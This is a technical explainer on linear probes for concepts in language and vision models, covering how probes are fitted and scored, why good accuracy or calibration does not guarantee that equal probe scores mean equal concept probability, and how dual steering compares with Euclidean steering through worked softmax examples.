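# Linear probes for concepts in neural networks: what their quality guarantees, and why steering with them changes other things

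## Representations, linear probes and steering

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts from such a list whether a human concept is present in the input. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, and a high total means it predicts that the concept is present. Researchers have fitted probes for many concepts, including plurality, sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness.

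A probe's weights form a vector in the same space as the network's activations, and moving the activations in the direction of that vector increases the probe's score. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations in the middle of a computation to try to make the network express the concept more strongly. It takes little compute, requires no retraining and often works, but it also often changes things that nobody meant to change.

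### How a representation becomes an output

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The vector it computes for the text at a given layer is the text's *representation* at that layer. Here, h is a representation at an intermediate layer, and λ is the final representation, from which the model computes its output. For the language models in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), λ has about 2,000 coordinates and the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens.

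Every token y in that vocabulary has a fixed vector of its own, γ_y, with as many coordinates as λ. This is the token's *output vector*, which the literature also calls its unembedding. To get from λ to probabilities the model takes the inner product of λ with each output vector, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′)

This is the softmax function. Language models also use it in their attention mechanism, and models such as CLIP use it to match captions to pictures, with the pictures taking the place of tokens.

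Adding a vector v to λ multiplies the formula's numerator for every token y by exp(v·γ_y), so no added vector can affect only "mother". How much each token gains or loses depends on how its output vector lies relative to v.

### Concepts as pairs of outputs

A model might continue the text "He is my" with "father" or "friend", or, with small probability, "mother". "Father" and "mother" form a *counterfactual pair* for the concept male-to-female, meaning two outputs that differ only in that concept. "Brother" and "sister" form another. "Friend" belongs to no pair because it does not express the concept either way.

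Pairs allow an exact definition of how strongly a representation expresses a concept. The *concept probability* is the total probability of the female members of all pairs, divided by the total probability of all members, male and female:

P(female | λ) = Σ P(female members) / [Σ P(male members) + Σ P(female members)]

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the model gives "father" 0.45, "mother" 0.05 and "friend" 0.50. The concept probability is 0.05 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.1. The *off-target distribution* merges each pair into one item, which removes the concept and keeps everything else. Here it gives 0.50 to the merged item "parent" and 0.50 to "friend".

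Park and colleagues use the same example to describe an ideal intervention, which would move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". The new probabilities could be 0.05 for "father", 0.45 for "mother" and 0.50 for "friend". The concept probability would then be 0.9, and the off-target distribution would be unchanged.

Word pairs work well for grammatical concepts. For their verb experiments, Park and colleagues assembled more than 300 pairs, such as "maintain" and "maintains", and used another language model to sort them. Pairs work poorly or not at all for other concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of tokens corresponds to truthfulness, and that a single pair can fit several concepts at once. Pairing whole inputs is no easier. Jiang, Rajendran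 and colleagues (2024) remark in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that even people struggle to write two contexts that differ in exactly one concept. Researchers therefore use labelled examples for most concepts of practical interest.

### Fitting a probe and scoring it

To build a linear probe, we collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it. We run each text through the network and store its representation λ at one chosen layer and position. Then we look for a direction β and an offset b such that β·λ + b is positive for texts with the concept and negative for texts without it. The weighted sum β·λ is the *probe score*.

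Logistic regression is the usual way to find β and b. It turns the score into an estimated probability, σ(β·λ + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), and adjusts β and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(β·λ + b) over the positive examples plus the average of −log(1 − σ(β·λ + b)) over the negative ones. The main alternative, the *mean difference*, requires no optimisation. It is the average of the positive representations minus the average of the negative ones.

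Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probed the language model LLaMA-7B for truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, labelled true or false, from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer that carry information between tokens) on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than chance in this test, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

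Park and colleagues took their labels from the model's own predictions. They ran 10,000 web texts through it and kept the representations whose three most likely next tokens all fell on the same side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. So "positive example" can mean a text that people judged to have the concept, or a text after which the model was about to express it. A probe trained on one kind of example may not work for the other.

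Probes need to be tested on examples that were not used to fit them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object in an image classifier, each from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified their own training pictures perfectly, because the representations had far more coordinates than there were pictures. On new pictures, half with the object and half without, their average accuracy was 81%.

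Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores the offset and stays the same if all the weights become ten times larger, so it doesn't measure how far a representation would have to move along β to change anything. Both measures describe how well a probe sorts representations that the network produced without intervention.

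### Steering by addition

To steer, one adds a multiple of the direction to the representation:

λ_t = λ_0 + tβ, with t > 0

Park and colleagues call this *Euclidean steering*, where t is the strength. It always raises the probe score by t times the squared length of β, but its effect on the output depends on the output vectors.

In the running example, suppose the addition leaves the softmax numerator of "father" unchanged and multiplies that of "mother" by 81. The concept probability then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever happens to "friend". If the addition also multiplies the numerator of "friend" by 9, the new probabilities of "father", "mother" and "friend" are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, the ideal result. If it multiplies it by 891 instead, they are 0.001, 0.009 and 0.99. The model now outputs "friend" almost every time, yet judged by the concept probability alone, the two interventions are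 equally successful. An *off-target change* is a change like this one, in something other than the concept one set out to alter.

In practice, people steer at intermediate layers more often than at the output, and they choose the strength by trial. Li and colleagues shifted the chosen attention heads by α times the standard deviation of their activity along the direction. They had no theoretical argument for the best α, so they tested a range of values and chose 15, with 48 heads. As they increased α, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell, since answers like "I have no comment" are truthful but uninformative. At a good setting, steering raised the combined score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Other work has found steering less dependable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors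 in Language Models*, reviews evidence that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular inputs, and that high strengths degrade the text.

### Measuring how far the output has moved

The standard measure of off-target change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same items it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z) / Q(z)]

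With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

Let P be the original off-target distribution from the example, with "parent" and "friend" at 0.50 each, and let Q be the distribution after the bad intervention, with "parent" at 0.01 and "friend" at 0.99. Then D(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), which is about 1.61 nats. Swapping the two gives D(Q ‖ P) = 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.5), which is about 0.64 nats.

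If the probability of "parent" falls further towards zero, the first figure grows without limit, while the second never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. With the original distribution first, KL divergence heavily penalises losing outputs that used to be likely. With the steered distribution first, it heavily penalises new outputs that used to be unlikely and penalises the losses only lightly. A steering method can be optimal under one order but not the other, so a claim that a method "minimises KL divergence" is incomplete without the order. Park and colleagues put the original distribution first when they measure off-target change.

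A concept without pairs has no off-target distribution to compute. Li and colleagues compared the model's full next-token distribution on ordinary web text with and without the intervention. This measure is cruder because it counts the intended change along with the unintended ones.

### From measuring instrument to lever

Probes were first meant to measure a network without influencing it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers. They probed an image classifier layer by layer, and the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user pick the concept. Given pictures of striped things and random pictures, they fitted a linear classifier and took the vector at right angles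 to its boundary, which they named a concept activation vector. They then calculated how the network's score for "zebra" would respond to an infinitesimal step along this vector, without actually moving the representation. By 2023 researchers were changing the activations themselves. Li and colleagues tried their probe's weights as a steering direction, alongside the mean difference. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, got a steering direction without a probe by subtracting the network's activity on one prompt from its activity on another.

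The reuse rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 5 papers using the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The strong claim that all features are directions is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, while the weak claim that some features are directions is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues would replace both with claims about one model, layer, feature and dataset. They also note that the theory covers only the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

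Two distinctions bear directly on steering. The first is between information that is present in a representation and information that the network uses; a probe can establish only that the information is present. The second is geometric. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of numbers. If one coordinate of a representation is made ten times larger and the next layer divides it by ten, the network still computes the same function. But a steering vector must now be ten times larger in that coordinate to have the same effect, while a probe's weight there must be ten times smaller to give the same score. Adding the probe's weights to the representation therefore steers the two equivalent networks differently.

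Park and colleagues address this mismatch with a method called dual steering. They prove a guarantee for it, assuming that representations with equal probe scores always have equal concept probabilities. In practice, researchers measure a probe's accuracy or AUROC on a few hundred or a few thousand representations that the network produced without steering. What can we expect from a probe with high accuracy or AUROC when we steer a representation?

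## The assumption that equal probe scores mean equal concept probability

The guarantee for dual steering rests on a strong assumption about the probe. Let W = 1 mean that the model's output is the target member of a counterfactual pair, such as "mother", and W = 0 that it is the base member, such as "father". Park and colleagues assume that for some direction β and offset b

P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b) for every λ.

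The concept probability on the left-hand side is a property of the network, while the probe's estimate on the right-hand side depends on λ only through the probe score β·λ.

All the representations with a given probe score form a *hyperplane*, a flat surface at right angles to β with one dimension fewer than the full space. The formula gives every point on a hyperplane the same value, so it implies the *invariance assumption* that all these points have the same concept probability. Under this assumption, in a space of 2,000 dimensions, we can move a representation any distance within its 1,999-dimensional hyperplane without changing its concept probability.

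Logistic regression estimates have the form of Park and colleagues' formula, which they call "basically the defining property of logistic regression", but the method returns a β and a b for any labelled data, whether or not the network obeys the formula. The formula must also hold "for every λ", which is far more demanding than anything in the fitting procedure because it includes representations that no text would ever produce, and steering often creates such representations. Park and colleagues call this requirement stringent, and it did not strictly hold in their own experiments.

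### Ranking, calibration and invariance

Someone who calls a probe good may mean that it ranks new examples correctly, that its probabilities on them are calibrated, or that the formula above holds. A probe can have the first property without the second, and both without the third.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) asked four language models whether answers to 500 medical exam questions were correct, using one correct and one wrong answer for each question. They fitted probes to the models' representations from 400 of the questions and tested them on the other 100. The probes ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as the models' probability of replying "Yes" did, and better than two other measures of the models' uncertainty.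 But the researchers found the probes' probabilities "severely miscalibrated".

To measure calibration, Mishra and colleagues sorted the test examples into ten bins by the probability the probe gave them. In each bin, they compared the average probability with the share of answers that were correct. If a probe gives 0.95 to a group of answers and 70% of them are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.25. A probe can have gaps like this in every bin and still have an AUROC of 1.

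Miscalibration is fairly easy to correct. Two standard methods are Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted logistic curve, and isotonic regression, which passes them through a step function that never decreases. Neither method can correct a failure of invariance, because both compute the new score from the old score alone. Two representations with the same score before the correction still have the same score afterwards, so if their concept probabilities differ, no recalibration can give both of them the right value.

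This limit on calibration is well known in statistics. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to everyone in a group where 60% have cancer, so it is calibrated for that group. But if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and 20% of the other half do, 0.6 is wrong for every person. Such errors don't lower accuracy as long as the true risk and the assigned risk fall on the same side of the decision threshold. A classifier can therefore be calibrated and have the highest possible accuracy, yet assign the wrong probability to every input.

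Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition that locates the error. Let S be the classifier's probability for an input, Q the true probability for that input, and C the average of Q over all inputs with the same S. The expected value of the loss that logistic regression minimises is then a sum of three terms:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss is the average KL divergence D(C ‖ S), and recalibration can remove it. The *grouping loss* is the average of D(Q ‖ C), which measures how much the true probability varies among inputs with the same score. The irreducible loss remains even if the score equals Q, because an input with a true probability of 0.6 may or may not have the concept.

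For a linear probe, inputs with the same score are those whose representations lie on the same hyperplane. If the invariance assumption holds and Q is the concept probability, the grouping loss is zero on any set of examples. But zero grouping loss does not imply that the assumption holds, because the loss is an average over the examples we have. If the concept probability varies in a part of the hyperplane that contains no examples, the average does not change.

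We also can't infer the grouping loss from the total loss, because a high total may come from a bad probe or from a concept that is hard to predict. Since Q is usually unknown, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the inputs with a given score into regions and compare the rates of positive labels. If the rate is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, inputs with the same score of 0.7 have different probabilities of being positive. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably where the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same method to the confidence scores of language models' answers.

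These tests also often concern a different probability from the one in the assumption. Mishra and colleagues' labels record whether an answer is medically correct, while Park and colleagues' formula describes what the model will output. The two probabilities differ greatly when a model is confidently wrong. Steering changes outputs, so the output probability is the relevant one.

Even a probe's ranking can be trusted only on the kind of example it was tested on. When Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to two other sets of medical questions, AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other, but it fell by only about 0.03 when they changed the medical specialty within the original set. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fitted probes on vision models to predict the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes,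 then applied them to the same layouts drawn in another style. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell moderately, from 0.91 to 0.65, but the predicted values were useless until the researchers rescaled them. Before rescaling, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell as low as −58.8.

Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the object positions from the representation of the vision model DINOv3, with an R² of 0.88. When they predicted the representation from the positions instead, R² was only 0.18, so most of the variation in the representation had no linear relation to the positions. Even in a simulated network with random, untrained weights, linear probes predicted the two input factors almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, although those factors accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in its features.

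A representation can therefore vary a great deal while its probe score stays the same. The invariance assumption could still hold, because this variation might not affect the concept probability, which Kutluozen and colleagues did not measure. They expect directions from such representations to steer well on familiar data and less well elsewhere, but leave testing this to future work.

### When the formula is exact

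At the output layer we can work out when the formula holds, without any data. Number the counterfactual pairs i = 1, 2, and so on, and let γ_i^0 and γ_i^1 be the output vectors of the base and target members of pair i. The odds of the concept are P(W = 1 | λ) / P(W = 0 | λ), and their logarithm is

L(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ_i^1) − log Σ exp(λ·γ_i^0)

with both sums running over the pairs. The softmax denominator appears in both probabilities and cancels, so "friend" and every other token outside the pairs drops out. Park and colleagues' formula is equivalent to L(λ) = β·λ + b. It holds everywhere exactly when L is a linear function of λ plus a constant, which means that L must have the same gradient at every point.

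To find the gradient, differentiate the first term. The result is

Σ γ_i^1 exp(λ·γ_i^1) / Σ exp(λ·γ_i^1)

This is the average of the target members' output vectors, with each vector weighted by the probability that the model gives to its token. The second term works in the same way, so

gradient of L = E[γ | W = 1, λ] − E[γ | W = 0, λ]

where E stands for this weighted average. In words, the concept's log-odds rise fastest in the direction that leads from the average base member to the average target member. Both averages depend on λ, because λ determines how the model divides its probability among the tokens.

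Suppose every target vector equals its base vector plus the same vector d. Then the two averages always differ by d, however the weights shift. If we substitute γ_i^1 = γ_i^0 + d into L, we can factor exp(λ·d) out of the first sum, which leaves L(λ) = λ·d. The formula is then exact, with β = d and b = 0.

The assumption always holds for a concept defined by a single pair of tokens. For example, if the concept is "the model answers Yes rather than No", its log-odds at the output layer are exactly λ·(γ_Yes − γ_No), so we can write down the perfect probe without training one.

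With several pairs and different difference vectors d_i, it is easier to look at the odds themselves:

P(W = 1 | λ) / P(W = 0 | λ) = Σ w_i exp(λ·d_i)

Here exp(λ·d_i) is the odds within pair i, for example the odds of "mother" against "father", and w_i is pair i's share of the probability of all base members. The overall odds are a weighted average of the odds within the pairs, so they can change when the odds within a pair change or when the weights shift between pairs. For the formula to hold everywhere, the overall odds must equal exp(β·λ + b), and sums of exponentials can satisfy this only if the set of target vectors is a shifted copy of the set of base vectors. Output vectors learned from text are unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

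In *FishBack* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues extend the geometric approach to intermediate layers and ask when all pairs have the same odds. A shared difference vector again ensures this at every λ. They also construct a case in which the odds agree at one point but not elsewhere. Two pairs have the difference vectors (1,0) and (0,1), and an intervention moves the representation along the line (t, 2t). The log-odds within the pairs are then t and 2t, which are equal only at t = 0.

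### A constructed example with two pairs

In this constructed example, the representation has two coordinates, λ = (λ₁, λ₂), and the concept male-to-female has two pairs. In pair A, "father" has the output vector (0,0) and "mother" has (2,0). In pair B, "brother" has (0,2) and "sister" has (2,3). The difference vectors, (2,0) and (2,1), are close but not equal. A probe with direction (1,0) has the score λ₁.

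The points (1,−2), (1,0) and (1,2) all have a probe score of 1. At the first of them the softmax numerators are 1 for "father", e² ≈ 7.389 for "mother", and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 for both "brother" and "sister". The concept probability is (7.389 + 0.018) / (7.389 + 0.018 + 1 + 0.018), or 0.879. The same calculation for all three points gives:

| λ | Pair A's share of the two pairs' probability | P("mother") within pair A | P("sister") within pair B | Concept probability | Gradient of the log-odds |
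|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.996 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.879 | (2, −0.03) |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | (2, 0.50) |
| (1, 2) | 0.003 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.982 | (2, 1.03) |

The second coordinate mostly controls whether the text is about parents or siblings. When it is low, the model gives nearly all of the probability to "father" and "mother", whose odds depend only on λ₁. When it is high, the probability goes to "brother" and "sister", whose odds also depend on λ₂. The probe score stays the same from the first point to the last, but the odds in favour of the female word rise from about 7 to 1 at the first point to about 54 to 1 at the last.

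Now suppose that we train and test a probe only near the first point, on representations with λ₂ between −2.5 and −1.5 and with varied values of λ₁. The log-odds in this example are

L(λ) = 2λ₁ + log(1 + exp(3λ₂)) − log(1 + exp(2λ₂))

In that range, the sum of the last two terms is at most 0.04 in absolute value. The probe σ(2λ₁), which has the same hyperplanes as the direction (1,0), is therefore within 0.01 of the true concept probability for every training and test example. It would rank examples almost as well as possible, and its calibration error would be negligible.

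At (1,2) the same probe gives 0.881, but the true value is 0.982. At (−1,4) it gives 0.119, but the true value is 0.881. No test on representations like the training examples could have revealed these errors, because in that range the network behaves the same as one in which the formula is exact. If we had trained the probe near (1,2), we would have found a direction close to (2,1), roughly 28 degrees from the first and just as accurate near that point.

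Testing a probe on a wider range of examples may still give little sign that examples with equal scores have different concept probabilities. Suppose that half of the examples with a score of 1 lie at (1,−2) and half at (1,2). A calibrated probe gives them all a probability of 0.930, although the true probability is 0.879 for one half and 0.982 for the other. Its yes-or-no predictions are the same as those based on the true probabilities. Its expected loss on these examples is about 0.25 nats, of which only about 0.02 is grouping loss and the rest is irreducible.

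The formula can also fail when the concept is linear by a common definition. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* defines a concept as linearly encoded if all of its pair differences are positive multiples of one direction, so the differences may vary in length. If we change the vector for "sister" in the example to (4,2), the differences become (2,0) and (4,0), which fit this definition. The odds within each pair now depend only on the probe score. Yet the concept probability is 0.892 at (1,−2) and 0.982 at (1,2), because the weight shifts from the pair with the shorter difference to the pair with the longer one.

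In this version the concept probability is above 0.5 when λ₁ is positive, below 0.5 when it is negative, and exactly 0.5 when it is zero. The probe therefore picks the likelier side at every point, even far from any data, but the invariance assumption is false on every hyperplane except λ₁ = 0. Picking the likelier side everywhere is thus a weaker condition than the one Park and colleagues assume.

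Lee and colleagues likewise list two separate claims, that all pairs of a concept lie in a shared subspace and that a linear probe can measure the concept. For a concept without pairs, such as truthfulness, there are no sums to compare, so we cannot use this calculation to check the formula.

### What the score has to capture

Park and colleagues say that their assumption formalises the idea of a probe that represents the concept "without any off-target entanglement". Here, that means that once we know the probe score, the other 1,999 dimensions of the representation must give no further information about how likely the concept is.

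Points with equal probe scores can have different concept probabilities if the score omits a feature that affects the probability. In the two-pair example, the score omits λ₂, the difference between talk of parents and talk of siblings, which affects the concept's probability although it is not part of the concept. The same problem can arise if the score includes an irrelevant feature. Suppose both pairs have the difference vector (2,0), so the true concept probability is σ(2λ₁), but the fitted direction is (2,1) because female words happened to occur with high λ₂ in the training texts. The points (1,0) and (0,2) then both have a probe score of 2, but their concept probabilities are 0.881 and 0.5.

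The assumption can hold even when the concept is correlated with other things in the data. For example, texts about mothers may mention childcare more often than texts about fathers do, but the formula can still be exact because it concerns the concept probability at each λ, not how often each λ occurs. Such correlations matter because they affect the fitting, as with the direction (2,1).

The assumption also allows tokens outside the pairs, such as "friend", to have different probabilities at different points on the same hyperplane. We can use a perfect probe to find the hyperplane where the concept probability is 0.9, but not to choose a point on it. Park and colleagues' theorem is about that choice.

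## What steering can guarantee when the assumption holds

Park and colleagues' theorem identifies the representation that has the desired probe score and changes the output distribution least, as measured by KL divergence from the original. Under two further conditions, this representation also has the least off-target change. The theorem relies on a second way of describing representations, in which adding a probe's direction makes sense.

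### The dual map

For a representation λ, take the average of all the output vectors, with each token's vector weighted by the token's probability:

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ_y

Park and colleagues call φ the *dual map*, and φ(λ) gives the *dual coordinates* of λ. The dual map is also the gradient of A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ_y), the logarithm of the softmax denominator. If A is strictly convex, no two representations have the same dual coordinates, so we can recover λ from φ(λ).

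A constructed model has five tokens and three coordinates and starts at λ₀ = (log ¼, log 3, log 1.25), or about (−1.386, 1.099, 0.223).

| Token | Output vector | Probability at λ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| father | (0, 1, 0) | 0.48 |
| mother | (1, 1, 0) | 0.12 |
| uncle | (0, 0, 0) | 0.16 |
| aunt | (1, 0, 0) | 0.04 |
| friend | (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 |

The dual coordinates are, in order, the total probability of "mother" and "aunt", the total probability of "father" and "mother", and the probability of "friend", so φ(λ₀) = (0.16, 0.60, 0.20). In this model the coordinates of λ are log odds. Both pairs have the difference vector (1,0,0), so the probe with this direction satisfies the invariance assumption exactly. The concept probability at λ₀ is 0.2.

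Moving in a straight line in λ produces different intermediate outputs from moving in a straight line in φ. Park and colleagues tried both between CLIP's representations of "a black dog" and "a white dog". A picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable at the midpoint in λ than at either end. At the midpoint in φ, the output was close to an even mixture of the two original distributions.

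A probe direction β is a linear functional that maps a displacement v of the representation λ to a change in the score, β·v. Euclidean steering uses β itself as the displacement. This is like adding a price list to a shopping basket. Both can have one number per product, and the prices determine the basket's cost, but adding prices to quantities is meaningless. Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering a "type mismatch" for this reason.

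Output vectors are functionals too, since λ·γ_y is a number, and φ(λ) is an average of output vectors. Adding β to φ(λ) therefore combines two objects of the same type. This is *dual steering*:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

Unlike adding β to λ, dual steering has the same effect in the two equivalent networks that Yao and colleagues describe, because rescaling a coordinate of λ multiplies the corresponding coordinates of β and φ by a common factor.

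### Steering as a constrained problem

To steer a representation λ₀ to a score c, we find the closest representation λ with β·λ = c. The result depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean steering uses Euclidean distance, so it moves λ₀ perpendicularly onto the hyperplane β·λ = c. Park and colleagues instead minimise D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), the KL divergence between the original and steered output distributions.

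The length of a step is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, also steer just before the output layer, where they search for added vectors that increase a reward. To limit the side effects they use a penalty based on KL divergence. Adding v to λ changes each token's *logit*, λ·γ_y, by v·γ_y, and for small steps

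KL divergence ≈ ½ Var(v·γ)

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the original distribution. A vector that changes all logits equally has no effect, because softmax cancels the change.

Suppose v raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The formula gives 0.125 nats if that token had a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0005 nats if it had a probability of 0.001, although v may be equally long in both cases.

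The formula is inaccurate for large steps. If v raises the logit by 5, the formula gives 3.1 nats for the likely token and 0.0125 for the unlikely one, while the exact values of D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) are 1.8 and 0.13. Entesari and colleagues also note that the approximation can be larger or smaller than the KL divergence. Park and colleagues' theorem uses the exact divergence, so it holds for steps of any size.

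### The closest point lies along β in dual coordinates

The theorem's first result is that if λ̂ minimises D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) among all representations with β·λ = c, then

φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Under softmax, log P(y | λ) = λ·γ_y − A(λ). Subtracting this from the same expression for λ₀ and averaging over the original distribution gives D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀).
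2. The gradient of A is φ, so the gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀).
3. Let v be any direction with β·v = 0. Moving from λ̂ along v keeps the score at c. Since λ̂ is a minimum, the slope in that direction must be zero, so (φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀))·v = 0.
4. Only multiples of β are at right angles to every such v. So φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀) = tβ.

The divergence is a convex function of λ, so conversely, any point on the hyperplane that satisfies the equation is a minimum.

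The proof guarantees the smallest total change in the output for a given change in the score. It doesn't involve the concept or use the invariance assumption, so it works for a perfect probe, a bad probe or a random vector.

Suppose we use the exact probe, (1,0,0), to raise the concept probability in the five-token model from 0.2 to 0.8, which requires raising the score from −1.386 to 1.386. Dual steering moves φ from (0.16, 0.60, 0.20) to (0.64, 0.60, 0.20). The total probability of the female words rises by 0.48, while the probability of "friend" and the combined probability of the two parent words stay the same. The new probabilities are 0.12 for "father", 0.48 for "mother", 0.04 for "uncle", 0.16 for "aunt" and 0.20 for "friend".

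Euclidean steering reaches the same score by adding 2.773 to the first coordinate of λ. This multiplies the softmax numerators of "mother" and "aunt" by 16 and leaves the others unchanged. After normalisation, the concept probability is again 0.8, but the probability of "friend" falls from 0.20 to 0.059. To keep "friend" at 0.20, its logit must also rise, by 1.386, so dual steering moves λ by (2.773, 0, 1.386), which isn't a multiple of β.

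### When the closest point also has the least off-target change

The theorem's second result concerns the off-target distribution, and it needs more conditions. One is that the output distributions are *concept-factorizable*, which means that every pair divides its probability between its two members in the same proportion. In symbols, there is a concept distribution P^W and an off-target distribution P^Z such that

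P(y) = P^W(w) · P^Z(z_i) if y is the member of pair i with concept value w,

P(y) = P^Z(y) if y belongs to no pair.

At λ₀ the concept distribution is 0.8 male and 0.2 female. The off-target distribution is 0.60 for the merged item "parent", 0.20 for "parent's sibling" and 0.20 for "friend". The probability of "father" is 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, and we calculate the other tokens' probabilities the same way. If we swapped the probabilities of "uncle" and "aunt", no single concept distribution would fit both pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that a distribution is factorizable exactly when the odds within all pairs are equal.

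When both distributions are factorizable, the log-ratio log [P_λ₀(y) / P_λ(y)] of a pair member is the sum of a log-ratio for the concept and a log-ratio for the merged item. Averaging over the original distribution gives

D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ · D(P^W_λ₀ ‖ P^W_λ) + D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ)

where m₀ is the total probability of all the pairs before steering, 0.80 in the example. The term with m₀ measures the change in the concept, and the remaining term measures the off-target change.

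The proof uses the invariance assumption here, to keep the concept distribution fixed across the hyperplane. m₀ also doesn't depend on where we steer, because it belongs to the original distribution. So the whole concept term is constant on the hyperplane, and the point with the smallest total divergence also has the smallest off-target change. In the example, the concept term is 0.80 × 0.832 = 0.665 nats at every point with a score of 1.386, and dual steering reaches the point where the off-target term is zero.

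Factorizability does not imply invariance. In the five-token model, the two pairs have equal odds at every λ, whichever direction we use as the probe, but only multiples of (1,0,0) satisfy the invariance assumption. Wang and colleagues therefore list the two conditions separately in their version of the theorem.

Taken literally, the conditions are very restrictive. The log-odds within pair i are d_i·λ, where d_i is the pair's difference vector. Park and colleagues require factorizability at λ₀ and on the entire target hyperplane, so (d_i − d_j)·λ must be zero at all these points. If steering changes the score, all pairs must therefore have the same difference vector d. The concept's log-odds are then exactly d·λ, and the invariance assumption holds only if β is a multiple of d. The theorem thus guarantees minimal off-target change only for a single direction, which we could compute from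 any one pair without fitting a probe.

The result may still be approximately true under weaker conditions. Wang and colleagues point out that factorizability matters only for the distributions that the interventions under comparison can reach, and that it holds approximately where the pairs' log-odds nearly agree. Park and colleagues accept that it may fail in practice, but argue that dual and Euclidean steering differ mainly in how they move probability between the pairs and unrelated tokens, a difference that doesn't depend on factorizability. In their experiments, dual steering preserved off-target distributions better than Euclidean steering even though the invariance assumption failed.

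### What happens when the score includes another feature

Suppose that female words in the training texts mostly appeared in text about parents, and that the fitted probe has the direction (1,1,0) instead of (1,0,0). Its score then also rises when the text is about parents rather than uncles and aunts. With an offset of −log 3, the probe gives the correct concept probability of 0.2 at λ₀. For the probe to give 0.8, its score must again rise by 2.773.

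The ideal outcome, with "mother" at 0.48 and "friend" at 0.20, is on the target hyperplane but is no longer the closest point. Its total divergence is 0.665 nats, all from the change in the concept. The closest point has a total divergence of only 0.245 nats, with 0.072 from the change in the concept and 0.173 from off-target changes. The actual concept probability there is 0.40 instead of 0.80, and the parent words' share of the two pairs' probability has risen from 0.75 to 0.95.

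Dual steering minimises the total divergence, which includes the divergence from changing the concept. When the concept term varies across the hyperplane, dual steering can therefore lower the total by changing the concept less than the score implies. With this probe, part of the increase in the score comes from talk of parents, which requires a smaller change in the output. Park and colleagues observed a similar shortfall in concept probability along their dual steering paths.

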